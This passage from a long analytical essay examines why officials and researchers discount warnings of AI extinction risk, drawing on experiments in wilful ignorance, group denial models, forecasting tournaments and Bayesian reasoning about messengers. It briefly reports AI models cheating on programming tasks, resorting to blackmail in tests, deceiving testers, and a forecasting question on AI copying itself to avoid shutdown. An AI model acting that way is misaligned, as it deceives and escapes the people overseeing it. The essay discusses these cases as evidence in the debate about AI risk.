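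According to figures reproduced in Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), 74 per cent of participants in the open version gave up a dollar to help the stranger. In the hidden version, 44 per cent never clicked to see the stranger's payoff. Among participants in that version whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, 37 per cent made the generous choice. Many people who would not knowingly take 4 dollars from a stranger to gain 1 were apparently willing to risk doing so by staying uninformed.

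Larson and Capra wondered whether participants had stayed ignorant merely to save a click or a few seconds. They repeated the experiment with paper folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. Even so, 53 per cent opened the folder that kept the stranger's payments hidden. But the experiment had only 54 students, and just half of them made the choices.

Laziness looks more important in Grossman (2014), *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*. There, 45 per cent of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the stranger's payments, 25 per cent when they had to click either way, and only 3 per cent when they had to click to stay ignorant. One explanation is inertia, and another is that ignorance is a poor excuse for people who had to ask for it. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, favor the second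 explanation for at least some participants, because people readily click for information when ignorance would not excuse a selfish choice.

An official who hears nothing about AI risk unless she commissions a study resembles the participants who had to click to become informed. She can stay ignorant without doing anything she would have to defend. If the study were already under way and she had to sign an order to stop it, she would be more like the participants who had to act to stay ignorant, only 3 per cent of whom did so.

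The basic finding is robust. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined experiments of this kind with 6,531 participants. Forty per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the researchers supplied it. But the rate of avoidance ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared, and small changes in the wording of the instructions could shift it. They also report that inattention and limited memory may explain a sizable share of what looks like deliberate ignorance.

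These experiments show that ordinary people will use ignorance as an excuse, even for a dollar, but not how often executives or ministers do. Executives have far more to gain, but journalists, employees and courts are also watching them. Participants risked hurting a stranger, while executives who ignore an extinction warning also risk their own lives, so the herpes tests may be a closer comparison.

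### How denial spreads through a group

Lind and the participants in these games decide alone, but most decisions about AI involve colleagues. The economist Roland Bénabou modelled how one person's denial affects another's in *Groupthink* (2013). In his model, members of a group receive the same bad news about a joint project, and each either accepts it or explains it away. Accepting it lets a person stop working on a bad project. Explaining it away lets her enjoy hope for a while and avoid dread, but she makes a worse decision.

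This example of the model uses invented figures. The department heads of an AI company have all staked their careers on one line of AI systems, which each thought 80 per cent likely to be sound. Then a report convincingly shows that the line is flawed. If a sound line goes ahead, each head gains 10. If they press on with a flawed one, each loses 10, of which 3 comes from her own department's work and 7 from her colleagues' work. Pressing on also takes effort worth 1.5. While they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread worth 0.4 times what they expect to gain or lose.

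If a department head's colleagues accept the report, they stop work. If she accepts it too, she also stops and ends up with 0. If she explains it away, she gains 4 from hope (0.4 × 10) but loses 1.5 in effort and 3 from the damage her own department causes. Her total is −0.5, so she does better to accept the report.

If her colleagues explain the report away, they press on and she loses 7 whatever she thinks. Accepting the truth adds dread worth 0.4 × 7, or 2.8, for a total of −9.8. If she joins in the denial, she loses the full 10 and another 1.5 in effort, but she has some hope in the meantime. She can't be fully confident, because she half knows that people at this company explain away all bad news. So she goes back to her old estimate of 80 per cent and expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6. That hope is worth 0.4 × 6, or 2.4, which brings her total to −9.1, so she now does better to explain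 the report away.

Whether a person accepts the same convincing warning can depend on how her colleagues' denial affects her. If their denial harms her, the truth becomes more painful to face, so denial spreads. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If their overconfidence helps her, as it might in a sales team with a decent product, their denial makes the bad news less bad for her and easier to accept. In a hierarchy, leaders' choices affect their subordinates more than the reverse, so subordinates tend to follow their leaders into realism or denial.

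Denial may also spread in a way that Bénabou's model doesn't include. If Tomas Lind's colleagues refuse to believe in the flaw, they won't help him repair it. That lowers his *q*, and he may then prefer not to take the test.

Bénabou expects collective denial most often in ventures that involve new and complex technology, usually make money but carry a small chance of disaster, and are hard for participants to leave. He was writing about banks and firms such as Enron, but the description fits AI companies whose staff hold much of their wealth in company shares. He acknowledged that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm, and he relied instead on case studies and official inquiries. One of his better pieces of evidence is that managers whose firms packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or financial analysts in other fields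 to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble. They probably would not have risked their own money if they had privately expected a crash.

### Evidence from AI researchers and companies

Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who signed the 2023 extinction statement, has described avoiding the subject himself. He has explained his change of mind in several public accounts, including the essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He had known the arguments for years but thought dangerous systems were too far off to worry about. He also wanted to feel that his work was good for the world and found it hard to accept that it might do great harm. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 persuaded him that the danger was closer, and he began to worry about his grandson's future.

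Bengio's account is valuable because he admits a fault, which people seldom do for advantage, but it supports both explanations. His wish to think well of his work is a motive for avoidance, yet he changed his mind when new evidence arrived, as the missing-evidence explanation predicts. His change of mind also fits Kunda's view that people give up a comfortable belief once they can no longer defend it. Bengio was explaining his earlier view in hindsight, and someone who has changed his mind may blame his old opinion on wishful thinking even if it was reasonable given what he knew then.

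Yampolskiy argues more generally that AI researchers and executives have an obvious conflict of interest. Their careers, funding, reputations and share options depend on developing AI freely, so they find it hard to accept that it may be unsafe and need regulation. He also reports that senior researchers feared how an earlier paper, on AI designed to be malicious, would affect AI research funding, and contacted its authors. If so, some researchers did judge a warning partly by its effect on their field's funding, though they may still have judged the danger itself correctly.

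A conflict of interest is a reason to look for bias, but Yampolskiy gives little evidence of how much bias there is. Financial interest is also a poor predictor of who has voiced concern. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had as much to lose from regulation as almost anyone, and all three signed the extinction statement. Yampolskiy's defenders can reply that signing had few consequences for them and that they may be in implicatory denial. Even so, their financial interest did not stop them from accepting the warning in public.

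Yampolskiy also defines denial of AI risk as rejecting the scientific consensus on it. But the consensus he describes exists mainly among people who work on AI safety, and people who doubt the risk have little reason to choose that career.

Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, was more cautious in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He judged that most skepticism about superintelligence at the time was honest intellectual debate. But he worried that large companies might later have a strong profit motive to spread doubt, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had done, and that they would probably succeed because the subject is uncertain and skeptics are easy to find. Such a company would not necessarily be avoiding the evidence itself, since its directors might believe the warning and pay others to dispute it. Officials who heard the doubts would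 then lack good evidence because of the company's motive, and nothing in the officials' own conduct would reveal that motive.

### Reminders of death

A warning of human extinction also reminds readers that they will die, and some psychologists would expect that reminder alone to make people reject the warning. In the 1980s Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed terror management theory, according to which people control their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's values. The theory predicts that people reminded of death will defend those values more strongly. An engineer who believes in technological progress might then respond to an extinction warning by believing in progress even more.

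In a typical experiment, half the participants write about their own death and the rest write about something neutral, such as watching television. All then judge essays that praise or criticize their country. In *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory*, Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) combined 277 experiments and found a fairly strong average effect, a correlation of 0.35. But psychologists tend to publish experiments that find an effect, which inflates such averages.

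Larger and more careful tests have been much less favorable. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated one of the classic experiments in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants and found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Pyszczynski and two colleagues reanalysed the data without the smallest laboratories and reported an effect among the laboratories that had taken the advice. *Mortality Salience Effects Fail to Replicate in Traditional and Novel Measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022), a study in Norway, also found no effect.

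None of these experiments used warnings about AI, so some people may still recoil from talk of extinction. But the theory is too uncertain to explain why a particular official or engineer did so. The studies of people who refuse medical results are better evidence that fear leads to avoidance, and they do not depend on the theory.

### What an accuser must show

Anyone can accuse an opponent of motivated avoidance, and the opponent may have no way to clear herself. If Marsh doesn't read the scientists' report, an accuser can say she is refusing to look. If she reads it and disagrees, the accuser can say she is weighing it selectively, and if she agrees but does nothing, that she is in implicatory denial. An accuser who would have made the charge whatever she did has learned nothing from her conduct, which in Bayesian terms has a likelihood ratio of 1.

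The charge also applies to people who give warnings. A safety researcher's salary, a campaigner's donations and an author's reputation may all depend on the risk being real. Someone who gave up a career in industry to work on AI safety would find it painful to learn that the danger was slight. The industry has far more money at stake than its critics, but people respond to their own income and standing, and a modest salary can matter as much to the person earning it as share options do to an executive.

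Experiments have found the same bias on opposing sides. In the legal negotiations, plaintiffs and defendants each rated the arguments for their own side as more compelling. Golman and colleagues also describe experiments in which participants heard speeches through static that they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to hear a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer, and nonsmokers worked harder to hear one that affirmed it. The nonsmokers were as selective as the smokers but were right about cancer, so showing that people have a motive for a belief does not show that it is false.

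In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a later survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) respond to the suspicion that safety research is a scheme to raise money. They write that if safety turned out to be easy and every safety researcher lost their job, humanity would still be better off for having considered the problem. That may be true, but it doesn't address the suspicion, since what is good for humanity may be bad for the researchers. They also say they cannot in good faith judge whether a skeptic has a hidden motive. That restraint is right unless an accuser has specific evidence, and the evidence needed depends on the kind of avoidance.

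Golman and colleagues count not looking as avoidance only if the person knew the information was available and would have declined it even if getting it took no time, money or effort. An official whose assistant misfiled a report meets neither condition. An official who knows about the report but is too busy to read it meets only the first, because she would read it if it took no time. Ignorance and lack of time are much weaker excuses for an official who has repeatedly turned down a ten-minute briefing and told her staff not to attend.

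To show that someone weighs evidence selectively, an accuser needs to find two pieces of evidence of similar quality that the person treated differently because of what they implied. Even then the difference may be innocent, since a researcher with good grounds for thinking a model safe is entitled to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. The case is stronger if the person's standards changed after his interests did, as when a scientist joins an AI company and then begins to reject a kind of test he used to rely on. He may have learned something there that justifies the change, so he should have a chance to explain it. Researchers can use statistical tests to look for the same pattern across many people.

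Proving implicatory denial requires showing that the person accepted the warning, could have acted on it and never seriously considered doing so. Private notes or colleagues' recollections might show this, but a public record of inaction is not enough. It is usually easier to prove that someone kept an organization ignorant, because somebody has to tell the staff what not to write down, and a staff member may keep that message.

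## Reasoned disagreement and distrust of the messenger

An official can read the evidence on AI risk and reject the warning without avoiding anything. She may have different expectations about how the world works from the people warning her, and so estimate a lower risk from the same evidence. She may also think they would give the same warning whether or not it was true. If either judgement is sound, she is not discounting the warning in the sense used here, and sending her the report again won't change her mind.

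### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a prediction tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an unusually good forecasting record, put it at 0.38 per cent, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments, in which case a longer discussion should have closed the gap.

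The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which included 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers or other researchers familiar with AI. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

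Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, by 2100. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but the debate was not the main reason. Of the six who lowered their forecasts, three said that governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously than they had expected.

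Misunderstanding does not explain the result well, because both groups could summarize their opponents' arguments accurately. The groups also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. Researchers and participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between them from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 per cent.

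Under Bayes' rule, two careful people can remain far apart after seeing the same evidence. The skeptic's 0.12 per cent estimate of catastrophe is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 832, and the concerned person's 20 per cent to odds of 1 to 4. If both learn something as telling as the alarm in the dam wall, with a likelihood ratio of 8, the skeptic's estimate rises to about 1 per cent and the concerned person's to 67 per cent. Both have used the evidence correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 66. Three independent pieces of evidence of that strength would bring the skeptic to 38 per cent.

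The starting odds came from broader beliefs. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The groups also disagreed about how much weight to give theoretical arguments with many steps. If each step of a five-step argument is 80 per cent likely, the whole argument holds only about a third of the time. Skeptics generally wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated. The groups would therefore have started from different odds and also assigned different likelihood ratios to the same argument.

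The skeptics and the concerned group were close on some questions. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The skeptics' median date was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

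The skeptics took the risk seriously despite their low estimates. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." An official who cites their estimates as a reason to do nothing draws a conclusion that several of them rejected.

The study can't show that the disagreement was purely a matter of reasoning. It had only 22 participants, picked because they disagreed. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the question was informative mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that new evidence had appeared, but they could not rule out a wish to agree with friends.

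### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the 2022 tournament's questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that in fact occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
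| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Each of the four results was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress, but the true figure is much lower because the results aren't independent. All four depend on how quickly the same kind of AI model improves.

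These results concern how fast AI improves, which is only part of how dangerous it is. A skeptic who doubted the danger mainly because they expected AI to improve slowly should have become more worried, but one who expects capable AI to be easy to control has learned little from the test scores. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People with better short-run forecasts were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

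The Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Late in 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. One reader cautioned that this meant five problems out of 15.

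The panel has since revised its views. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had expected less from AI, moved further, as people open to evidence should.

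Even so, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders predict. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Its experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2 per cent by 2050. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population, which almost anyone would consider far more likely than extinction. The gap is therefore probably wider than the two figures suggest.

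### What opponents disagree about in public

Similar differences appear among people who were not study participants. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview program, from 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82 per cent of these pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible.

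Koçak and colleagues then looked for the root of each contradiction, a disagreement that would remain even if the others were settled. Beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40.1 per cent of the roots, forecasts for 25.7 per cent, present or past facts for 19.0 per cent, and values for only 11.1 per cent. The share for facts was about half of what one would expect from how often speakers relied on factual premises.

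Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both appeared on the program, are an example of reasoned disagreement. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defensive AI systems blocking hostile ones much as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy replies that permanent safety would require enormously complex software that never has a fault, and that humanity would get no second chance after a fatal mistake. Both consider extinction unacceptable and largely agree about what today's systems can do, so another report on those systems probably wouldn't bring them closer to agreement.

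Koçak and colleagues warn that they studied reasons people stated in public, which may not be the reasons that formed their opinions. On Kunda's account, wishes affect belief most where the evidence is thin, and evidence about causes and the future is thinner than evidence about the present. An executive who wanted to believe that his product was safe would therefore probably argue about causes and the future. The pattern fits motivated reasoning about as well as it fits honest disagreement.

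The large number of pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they all come from 193 conclusions by guests whom one host invited. For about three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection, the language models supplied at least one premise the speaker had left unstated. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only the extraction, not the later comparison of opposing arguments.

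### Probabilities without a method

Some skeptics reject probability estimates of AI existential risk altogether. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates are vague intuitions and fears presented as measurements. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many houses, but nobody has records of civilizations that built superintelligent machines, or a tested theory from which to derive the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence before taking the figure seriously.

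Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to them, and that it cannot do so with a number its own forecasters are unable to explain. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Institute's expert panel.

The adversarial collaboration supports them on one point. The skeptics' first estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from 0.0000001 per cent to 3 per cent. The highest was 30 million times the lowest, which would be hard to explain if either figure came from a reliable method.

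However, if nobody can justify a high estimate, the same is true of a low one, so the argument gives officials no reason to treat the risk as negligible. They also have to decide whether to act. Suppose Helen Marsh turns down a rule that costs 10 billion euros and would prevent damage of 100 billion, and she has no better rule to wait for. Her decision makes financial sense only if the danger is less than 10 per cent likely, so she has relied on a probability even if she never wrote one down.

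One skeptic in the collaboration thought that a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy. If so, a rough estimate is good enough, though not one that might be wrong by a factor of millions. The democratic argument is stronger than the others. Marsh can reasonably give almost no weight to a bare probability and ask for the reasons behind it, but she still has to consider them. The democratic argument is also much weaker against a duty to report incidents than against a ban.

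### Theories without a test

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, dispute the reasoning in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by current methods will acquire alien goals and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory about future AI deserves belief only if it also makes predictions about present AI that could turn out wrong. They argue that the book offers parables instead, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't count friendly behavior as evidence of friendly goals because companies train their models to appear friendly. The same reasoning would allow someone to suspect a kind colleague of planning harm, however kindly the colleague behaved.

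Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but gave them many other desires. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can alter only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they expect it to give much more predictable results. They also think AI will become powerful gradually, which would leave developers time to notice and correct problems, as OpenAI did between its first GPT model and GPT-5.

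The book's appendix does cite evidence, including models that cheated on programming tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests. Barnett and colleagues answer that people cheat and blackmail too, so these cases suggest human motives rather than alien ones. That answer is a large concession, because human motives can be dangerous too. A reader of the essay pointed out that a superintelligent person with selfish aims might also be a disaster.

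Another reader argued that some behaviors may not appear until a system is capable enough to deceive its makers, so their absence today would not be evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it needs other evidence for the danger.

The charge of unfalsifiability is also weaker against other people who give warnings. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration said they would be less worried if by 2030 testers had found no AI system able to self-replicate and avoid shutdown, so they had named in advance an observation that would count against their view. Barnett and colleagues relied on how rarely anyone had caught AI systems plotting against people as of November 2025, and they would have to revise that argument if such cases became common.

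### Cheap talk and costly signals

The people discussed so far disagree about the danger itself. Many officials have neither the time nor the training to argue about that, so they have to judge the people who warn them instead.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a passenger tells a driver which way to turn. The listener learns little from it if the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true. A costly signal is a statement backed by a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would be unlikely to make.

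Suppose Marsh thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is gravely dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. An AI company then warns her about the danger. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the company would give this warning if the danger were grave, and an 80 per cent chance even if it were slight, because talk of immense power attracts investors. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, so her estimate rises only to about 11 per cent.

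Next she watches what the company does. She believes that, having given the warning, it would postpone its next model in 40 per cent of cases if the danger was grave and in 5 per cent if it was slight. If the company does postpone, the likelihood ratio is 8:

posterior odds = 1/9 × 1.125 × 8 = 1

Her estimate is now 50 per cent. If the company carries on, the ratio is 60/95, or about 0.63:

posterior odds = 1/9 × 1.125 × 0.63 ≈ 0.08

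This is a probability of about 7 per cent, lower than before the company said anything. So a firm that warns and keeps building can leave a sensible listener less worried than if it had stayed silent and she had never thought to watch it.

How much building AI counts against a company's warning depends on how likely Marsh thinks a frightened company would be to build it anyway. If competition would keep a frightened company building in 90 per cent of cases, the second ratio is 90/95 and she ends at about 11 per cent, so the warning keeps nearly all of its small effect. Amodei's argument for staying in the race is, in effect, a claim that competition keeps his company building despite its fears.

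A sacrifice is easier to interpret when the person making it gains nothing else from it. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to speak out, as one did at Anthropic in September 2026, is probably sincere. Anthropic's delay to its next model was also a sacrifice, but a far smaller one than cancelling the model would have been, and a company can have commercial reasons to postpone a product. A sacrifice is evidence that the speaker believes the warning, but the speaker may still be mistaken, so Marsh also needs some reason to think that the speaker knows more than she does.

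### The suspicion of hype and regulatory capture

Critics suspect that company warnings serve purposes besides hype. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by supporting safety requirements that large firms can afford but new competitors can't. Another is diverting attention from harms that AI already causes.

Kayser-Bril (2026) works for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that reports on automated decision-making. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, he writes that tobacco companies fought regulation by calling for more research, whereas AI companies divert attention to dangers that do not exist yet. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That March, some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language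 models, but none of them observed it. By September, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

This sequence would look the same if von der Leyen had been persuaded of the danger and had separately come to worry about European competitiveness. Kayser-Bril cites no internal document or witness showing that executives planned a diversion, and he presents a secret meeting as the less likely possibility. The broken moratorium is better evidence, but it is also ambiguous, because an executive can want every company to stop and still see no point in stopping alone.

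Kayser-Bril also says that the nuclear industry never tried anything like this and always played down the risk of accidents. He takes the contrast as a sign of AI companies' cunning. It could equally suggest that the companies mean what they say, because frightening the public about one's own product is normally bad for business.

The suspicion about motives also applies to only some of the people who gave the warning. It does not apply to the signatories of the 2023 statement who had no AI product to sell, or to Matheny, who was writing about extinction risks long before these companies existed.

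### Predictions that failed

People also judge messengers by their track records. Barnett and colleagues write that Yudkowsky and Soares made arguments about AI for many years without anticipating language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave well. They add that when new evidence seemed to contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, the two said their theory had always allowed for it.

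A single false alarm can badly damage the credibility of a little-known messenger. Suppose Marsh thinks a certain campaigner is equally likely to be careful or an alarmist. A careful campaigner would warn about 80 per cent of dangerous technologies and 10 per cent of harmless ones, while an alarmist would warn about every technology. The campaigner's first warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6. If it proves false, Marsh will think there is only a 1 in 11 chance that the campaigner is careful, because an alarmist was ten times as likely to have given it. The likelihood ratio of the next warning then falls to about 1.07, and she is right to give it hardly any weight.

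Anyone who distrusts a forecaster because of a failed prediction has to be sure that it did fail. Someone who gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance isn't proved wrong when it doesn't happen, just as a dam gauge isn't broken because most of its alarms are false. A prediction about 2040 can't have failed by 2026. If a warning of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the public record of such warnings can contain only false alarms and unresolved predictions. It is fairer to judge people by their predictions about intermediate steps, such as what AI systems will be able to do in two years. By that measure, many people who expected slow progress have also lost credibility.

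### When distrust becomes an excuse

Distrust of a speaker is a good reason to ignore unsupported claims but a poor reason to ignore evidence that others can check. If an AI company reports that its model deceived its testers, a skeptic can ask for the test records and have an independent laboratory repeat the work. The company's motives hardly matter if the laboratory gets the same result. If the company refuses access, the skeptic has a better reason to distrust it.

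Distrust also has to apply to reassurance. An official who dismisses an executive's warning as marketing, then relies on the same executive's assurance the next week that new rules are unnecessary, is inconsistent about conflicts of interest. So are readers who reject companies' warnings but accept the rebuttal by Barnett and colleagues without considering that Barnett and colleagues run an AI company. Their arguments about evolution and training may be right, and readers can examine both these and the arguments for the danger without trusting the people who make them.

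Suppose Marsh tells her staff not to read the scientists' report because "the AI companies say the same thing to raise money". The companies' motives are a reason to set aside their own statements, but they bear on the report only if the companies paid for it or supplied its data. Marsh could check that with a telephone call. If she doesn't, she is using her distrust of the companies to avoid examining the report.

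## How the explanations can be told apart

An official who won't read a report because she distrusts its source behaves just like one who won't read it because she fears what it contains. Asking them why doesn't help much, since both can say they distrust the source and may believe it. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to change something about the situation and see whether the person's belief changes.

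### Two officials who reach the same figure

Two invented colleagues at a ministry, Owen Pryce and Ines Duarte, each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent. After an AI company sends them an alarming study of its own model, each says about 2.5 per cent.

Pryce thinks the company would have published something alarming whether or not the danger was real, so he gives the study a likelihood ratio of only 1.25:

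posterior odds = (2/98) × 1.25 ≈ 0.0255

Duarte has no complaint about the source. If she were impartial she would give the study a ratio of 10, which would take her to about 17 per cent. But two years ago she persuaded the ministry to drop its safety rules, and accepting the study would mean admitting a serious mistake. Without noticing, she gives it a tenth of its proper weight. Weight here means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because on a log scale separate pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying. A tenth of the logarithm of 10 is the logarithm of 1.26:

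posterior odds = (2/98) × 10^0.1 ≈ (2/98) × 1.26 ≈ 0.0257

Both results work out to a probability of 2.5 per cent. More evidence of the same kind would not tell the two officials apart either. After ten independent studies like this one, from ten companies that Pryce distrusted equally, Pryce would put the probability at 16 per cent and Duarte at 17.

If a university laboratory with nothing to gain had sent the study instead, Pryce would have given it a ratio of 10 and gone up to 17 per cent, while Duarte would still have said 2.5. If the minister had promised beforehand that nobody would be blamed for dropping the rules, Duarte's estimate would have risen toward 17 per cent and Pryce's would have stayed the same. A ministry that knew only their two answers could not tell whether to find a disinterested source or promise that nobody would be blamed.

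### Why reactions to evidence are weak proof of motive

Political scientists call this problem observational equivalence, meaning that two different causes produce the same observations. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) gives a general version. In Little's model, people want to be right but also want to believe certain things. He shows that for each of them there could be a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person who has no preferred beliefs but would hold identical beliefs after seeing any evidence. Pryce is roughly that person for Duarte. Comparing how opposed groups respond to information therefore cannot reveal a motive, and nobody can clear Duarte by showing that an impartial person might have reacted as she did. Druckman and McGrath describe one instance of this problem in their objection to the climate studies, which is that people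 who want the truth may trust different sources.

In the most common experiments on political bias, researchers either describe a study's methods identically to everyone but tell some people it reached a welcome conclusion and others an unwelcome one, or they attribute identical information to a friendly or a hostile party. People usually rate the welcome version more highly. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that both designs change not only how welcome the information is but also how plausible it looks given a person's existing beliefs.

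The effect of plausibility can be large. Suppose Pryce reads a report from a laboratory he has never heard of and thinks it equally likely to be competent or incompetent. A competent laboratory is right 90 per cent of the time, and an incompetent one is right half the time. Pryce puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 2 per cent. If the laboratory reports that the model is safe, he should raise the chance that it is competent to 64 per cent. If it reports that the model is dangerous, he should lower it to 19 per cent. Someone who also starts with even odds on the laboratory's competence, but is 80 per cent sure that the model is dangerous, should lower the chance of competence to 34 per cent after a reassuring report and raise it to 60 per cent after an alarming one. Neither person's conclusion depends on what they want to be true. The head of research who faulted only the alarming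 report could have been reasoning in this way.

*Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, from Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, proposes separating political loyalty from the habit of defending existing beliefs by choosing a subject so new that people have no beliefs about it yet. If the two parties still split over the evidence, their earlier opinions about that subject can't be the reason. For AI risk, the method is less conclusive than it sounds, because someone who has never considered the subject still has views about how fast the world changes and how often companies exaggerate.

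### Experiments that isolate the motive

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, gave people messages from which an impartial person would learn nothing. He asked Americans factual questions on subjects that divide the parties, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, and he paid them according to their accuracy. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one. Because they had judged their guess equally likely to be too high or too low, they had no reason to trust "higher" more than "lower".

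The roughly 900 participants who preferred one party rated messages that suited it, on average, 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was wider among strong partisans. These participants also trusted false messages more than true ones, by 6 points. Many of their initial guesses already erred in the direction they liked, so a message pointing further that way was both welcome and false.

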